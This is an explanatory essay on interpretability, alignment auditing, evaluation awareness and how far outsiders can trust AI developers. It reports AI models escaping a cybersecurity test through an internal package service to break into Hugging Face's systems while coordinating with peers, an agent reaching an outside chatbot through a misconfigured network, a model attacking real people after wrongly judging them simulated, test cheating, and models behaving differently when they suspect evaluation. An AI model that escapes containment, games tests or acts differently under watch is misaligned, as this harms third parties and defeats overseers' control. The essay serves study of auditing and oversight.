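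A reader of Nanda's essay suggested a way to avoid having to prove that nothing was missed. If researchers understand 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception it contains. But someone pointed out in reply that the "understood" part could still contain hidden information, for example in the exact values of activations that people have only roughly labeled. Another reader thought that existing explanations cover at most 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they try to explain. Today, a model reduced to the parts that people understand would be far less capable than the original.

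### Combining imperfect methods

Nanda recommends using interpretability as one of several layers of defence. If three methods each miss 20% of problems, and their errors are independent, all three miss only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of problems. But if 10% of problems are invisible to all three, together they miss slightly more than 10%. A fourth method that also missed those problems would hardly improve on this, however well it did on the rest.

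Interpretability is therefore most valuable when it fails on different problems from other methods. *AuditBench* gives some support for combining methods for this reason. In one group of models, the agent found scepticism about AI regulation in one of 16 attempts without a sparse autoencoder and in eight with one. But two text-based tools did better, with 15. For the models that praised Anthropic's researchers, none of the tools that used activations helped. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts in one group and 14 of 16 in another by having the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the clue it needed.

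More tools don't always produce better results. Agents that could read the automated testing tool's transcripts asked the model fewer questions of their own and missed behaviours they would otherwise have found. Sometimes an agent had the right evidence but didn't see what it meant. In a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. It may be safer to run several searches separately and pool their findings than to give one investigator every tool.

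### Models that suspect a test

If a model recognises tests, every method that relies on watching its behaviour can miss the same problem. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, warns that a model able to both deceive and recognise evaluations could look harmless during them and act differently in use. Adding more behavioural tests won't help if the model recognises all of them.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes figures from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, an AI judge concluded from readings of the model's internals that it had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. For three earlier models the figure was between 32% and 36%. cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

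The size of the error depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it classifies as real and in none that it classifies as tests. If it recognises a random 43% of tests, auditors will see misbehaviour in 1.14% of all tests and can correct for the difference. But the situations that could lead a model to do something terrible are often the most contrived. If the model recognises all of those as tests, auditors will see no misbehaviour in them.

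Suspecting a simulation can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An auditor who dismissed the behaviour for that reason would be too optimistic about the model.

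Developers can't assume that monitoring models in everyday use will catch what tests miss. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

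Interpretability may help here, because researchers can look for signs of suspicion in a model's activations and try to suppress them. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model, in which simple activation steering was more effective than complex methods. But steering can also create false evidence. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered their models towards honesty, the models often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

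## Can outsiders trust what developers say about the limits of their understanding?

Few people outside an AI company can search its models for hidden problems, so most of what the public knows about the gaps in developers' understanding comes from the developers. Outsiders can believe the general admission that nobody fully understands these models, because independent researchers who study openly available models say the same. But outsiders have much less reason to trust a developer's account of how large the gaps are, unless someone else could check it.

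### General admissions and specific ones

The best-known admission is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He wrote that people are right to be alarmed that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". A company could truthfully say this whether it understood 1% of its model or 80%.

Developers were still making similar remarks in 2026. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying of AI's growing abilities that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". The word "fully" makes this almost impossible to refute. They also quote Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic: "Alignment auditing is starting to get really hard". Hubinger is more informative because he names one activity and says it is getting harder, but he doesn't say how often audits fail.

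Amodei's essay also contains claims that are specific enough to be wrong. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Those figures imply that the company had found at most about 3% of the concepts. But the billion is a guess, and if the true number were 100 million, the share would be 30%. The number of features also depends on how large a dictionary the researchers choose to train, and some features may not match anything the model uses. The 3% is therefore only a rough sign that much was missing.

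Another of Amodei's specific claims may have been too pessimistic. He wrote that the vast majority of neurons in Anthropic's early language models were "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts". Cammarata's later estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job suggests that this isn't true of newer models and may not have been true of the old ones. Later researchers had something to test because Amodei had described the neurons instead of just calling the model mysterious.

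He also bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models, like an MRI scan, within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). Anthropic's nearer goal was that by 2027 interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". The deadline could be the start or the end of that year, and the essay doesn't define "reliably" or say which problems count. In *AuditBench*, an agent with the best tool found planted behaviours in 58% of attempts, which is "most" but which few people would call reliable. Hubinger's remark suggests that Anthropic had not reached the goal by September 2026.

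Anthropic's technical publications are usually more precise than its chief executive's essay. For example, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts, and Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 apparently acted on a belief that it was being tested. Outsiders can use the second figure to see how often this problem affected the audit, but not to correct the audit's other results.

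### Reasons to exaggerate

Developers can make money by claiming to understand their models. Amodei notes that companies avoid using AI for some financial and safety-critical work because nobody can set firm limits on its errors, and that the law requires lenders to be able to explain mortgage decisions. He also wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability for commercial advantage in industries that value explanations. A bank might buy an unfaithful explanation, since data scientists surveyed by Kaur and colleagues were just as confident in falsified charts as in real ones.

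Developers can also benefit from saying they don't understand their models. Amodei used the gap in understanding to argue for more research funding, to recruit staff and to support American controls on chip exports to China, which he said would give interpretability time to catch up. He also argued that the field was too immature for governments to require companies to scan their models. So the same admission supported both caution about AI in general and light regulation of companies like his own. But he had favoured export controls for years and thought them worthwhile apart from any benefit to interpretability, so he probably didn't exaggerate the gap just to justify them.

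It is also hard to infer a company's motives from its spending on interpretability. In an interview in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei cited Anthropic's early investment in the field as a sign of its commitment to safety, because the work then had little or no commercial value. The investment is also consistent with his plan to profit from the work later. Still, the low commercial value at the time makes it better evidence of sincerity than anything the company spends now.

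Critics of interpretability also have interests. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) complains that the field reliably generates hype and owes much of its attention to enthusiasm from grantmakers and Anthropic's leaders. The article recommends studying patterns across many neurons instead of individual parts, a rival approach that its author works on.

There is less evidence that developers excuse failures by saying that nobody understands their systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described how they escaped, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. The models had used an internal service for storing software packages to pass messages to each other and to reach the internet. That account doesn't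 explain why they tried to escape. For that, investigators had to rely on the models' written reasoning, in which one agent noted that the attack was out of bounds and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, calls the leading companies "lousy messengers" on AI safety but thinks it would be foolish to ignore them. Probability supports both halves of this. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has large gaps in its understanding. If it has them, it will admit to them 90% of the time. If it doesn't, it will still claim to have them 60% of the time, because the claim helps it raise money. Hearing the admission should raise the outsider's estimate only to 60%:

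0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

If the company gained nothing from a false admission and would make one only 10% of the time, the estimate should rise to 90%. Admissions that hurt a company are therefore much better evidence than those that help it.

### How to make a statement checkable

Leavitt and Morcos want interpretability researchers to state beforehand which results would count for or against their hypothesis. Otherwise, they warn, researchers can choose the examples that fit it or read their own expectations into a picture.

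For example, a company might say that it understands how its model refuses harmful requests. Nobody can test that claim as it stands, but the company could predict that suppressing a certain pattern of activations will cut refusals on 200 new requests from 95% to below 20%, while suppressing a random pattern of the same size will leave them above 90%. If it gives this prediction to an outsider before running the experiment, it can't adjust the claim to fit the result. The random pattern, like a null model, is there to check whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect.

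Outsiders can test a claim of ignorance in a similar way, by choosing the 100 internal changes whose effects Chloe's company must predict. If the company is right that it can predict only about 10% of them, it will usually get between 4 and 16 right. If it gets 50, it has underestimated its understanding. A company that wanted to look ignorant could guess badly on purpose, so outsiders should also give the same 100 changes to an independent team with the same access. If that team gets 50 right, people can understand more about the model than the company's low score suggests.

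The outsider also has to keep the list of changes secret until the test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes confidential tests of models' outputs that already work roughly this way. It quotes Google DeepMind researchers saying that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and reports that the secure computation for one biosecurity test took just over a minute. Testing claims about a model's internals would be harder, because the evaluator would need to change activations as well as send prompts.

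Readers also need to know about failures. If a company tries to explain 40 behaviours and publishes only the ten explanations that worked, readers can't tell that its success rate is 25%. The "quarter of prompts" figure that Lindsey and colleagues reported is valuable because it accounts for the prompts for which their method didn't help.

Even honest researchers can't find every failure in their own work. Leavitt and Morcos describe how some critics of heatmaps designed new versions to fix the flaws they had found, and how others then found serious flaws in those. The critics knew what had gone wrong with earlier methods and still missed problems in their own, so outside checks are useful even when nobody doubts a developer's motives.

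### Google DeepMind changes course

Google DeepMind provided a good example of a developer making an admission against its own interest in March 2025, when its researchers announced they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. According to AI Frontiers, these had been the team's leading approach to mechanistic interpretability, but the results were disappointing. When the researchers used them to detect harmful intent in users' requests, they did worse than a simple baseline.

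This is believable partly because the researchers were criticising a method they had invested in. They also compared it with a simpler method, which performed better. The result undermines the claim that sparse autoencoders had become the best tool for detecting harmful requests. It doesn't show that their features are meaningless, since a feature can correctly describe part of a computation and still be a poor detector of such requests.

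Later that year, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* extended this approach to the team's work in general. The team would judge its tools by how well they performed on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the safety problems it cares about. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of the proposal, broadly supports this and describes one success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on a test of misaligned behaviour, perhaps because it recognised the test. When researchers subtracted a pattern of activations associated with that recognition, the score rose to a more believable 8%.

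The review's main objection is that the proposal doesn't explain how researchers would notice if a proxy task stopped tracking the real problem. The 8% shows why this matters, because it may be closer to how the model behaves in normal use, or the subtraction may have caused some of the bad behaviour, just as steering models towards honesty in *AuditBench* produced false confessions. To find out which, researchers would need to know more about what the subtraction did inside the model.

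Google DeepMind's public descriptions of its tools were more optimistic than its researchers' conclusions. VandeHei and Allen report that in December 2025 Google DeepMind released a large set of interpretability tools and called them "a microscope" for seeing what models are "thinking about". The tools may well be useful for exploring a model, but someone who read only the announcement would expect much more from them than someone who also knew that sparse autoencoders had lost to a simple baseline.

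Some researchers still aim for full understanding. Amodei's main argument, which Nanda once accepted, is that a model's internals could reveal deception that doesn't show in its outputs. Amodei also points out that developers can find jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) only one at a time. If they could see what knowledge a model contains and how its safeguards work, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

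These arguments show why full understanding would be valuable, but not that anyone can achieve it. Cammarata's work offers some support for the idea that it is achievable. If neurons are as readable as he thinks, some of the pessimism of 2025 was a reaction to one tool's failure. A project can also be worthwhile even if it will probably fail, which is roughly how Paul Christiano sees ARC's work, with its 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals.

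An article in AI Frontiers argues that the aim itself is unrealistic. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in their head might take up a kilobyte, a billion times less. If such a short explanation existed, developers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same job. The article also cites a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers took months to find a group of parts involved in one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

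The argument about size is convincing against a one-paragraph explanation of a whole model, but weaker against a very long explanation that people consult a little at a time, as engineers do with a chip's documentation. The months of work on Chinchilla are also a less serious objection now that AI agents can run many of the experiments, though the problem with the changed format remains.

### Safety cases

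*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigor of safety cases for aircraft.

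Outsiders could use a safety case to test a developer's claims of understanding, because it has to state what its argument depends on. Suppose a company argues that its model can't secretly steal data because a monitor would see the plan in its chain of thought. A reviewer can then ask how often the model leaves such plans out, and what would stop the theft if it did. If the company instead argued that the model can't steal data because it has no internet connection, the argument would depend much less on understanding the model.

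OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, relies mainly on the second kind of argument during training. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI accepts that it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so it isolates models from the internet while it trains them and monitors everything they do. This admission is more credible than most because OpenAI rebuilt its research systems to act on it. Before staff can use a research model, and again before the public can, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence isn't good enough, OpenAI says it may stop training or withhold the model.

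Isolation can have unnoticed gaps too. On 20 September, an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot through a badly configured part of OpenAI's network. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a system that it says can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An outsider with access could check that figure by timing a stop, but most statements about how well a company understands its models can't be checked by such a simple measurement.

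OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases cover technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents. As 日本時事新聞 describes the November guidelines, they don't require OpenAI to estimate how much of a model's computation it can explain, or to record predictions about the model's internals before testing them. Outside testers examine the most capable models before release, but an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversee the decisions.

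### Outside auditors

Six companies have agreed to let outsiders check more of their work. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. In December the companies agreed on deadlines, and the White House said each would hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027.

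The published commitments don't specify what the auditors may examine or whether they must publish what they find. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that there is no set date by which they must finish. A company could apparently meet the deadline by hiring a firm to review its written procedures. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, so an auditor could assess them without testing any claim about how the models work.

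An auditor with enough access could choose the internal changes for a prediction test, repeat a company's analysis on a network with random weights, and ask for the explanations that failed. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the auditing organisation AVERI in January 2026. It has proposed four levels of assurance for AI audits and, according to MINT Research, argues that credible audits depend on deep access. Such access also makes a model easier to steal, so companies have a legitimate reason to limit it as well as a self-interested one.

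The auditor must also be free to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that outside assessors sign confidentiality agreements and need the company's written approval before they publish. OpenAI says it reviews their work for confidentiality and accuracy, and never makes payment depend on the results. But a right of approval makes published findings harder to interpret. Suppose four of ten assessments are unfavourable and a company blocks two of those four. Readers will see two unfavourable results out of eight, or 25% instead of 40%. The paper contains no evidence that OpenAI has done this, but an outsider couldn't tell from the published results.

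Developers could handle outside reviews of their claims about understanding the way OpenAI handled an earlier review of its tests of an open model. OpenAI recorded which of the outside experts' recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others, so readers could see where the two sides disagreed and judge OpenAI's reasons.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, goes further by bringing four organisations on site: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its rules cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Goodfire has the skills to test claims about a model's internals, but its researchers have argued that neurons are more readable than people thought, so it would be sensible for another assessor to repeat any finding that a model is easy to understand. OpenAI backed Californian bills on standards for AI auditors and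 on independent safety assessments in *AI policy window*, so more general rules may follow.

Auditors also have limits. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident and found so much evidence that it had to "heavily delegate" its analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". This admission is useful, but it doesn't show how much the agents missed. METR could estimate that by testing the agents on known cases, as AISI did for its cheating monitor.
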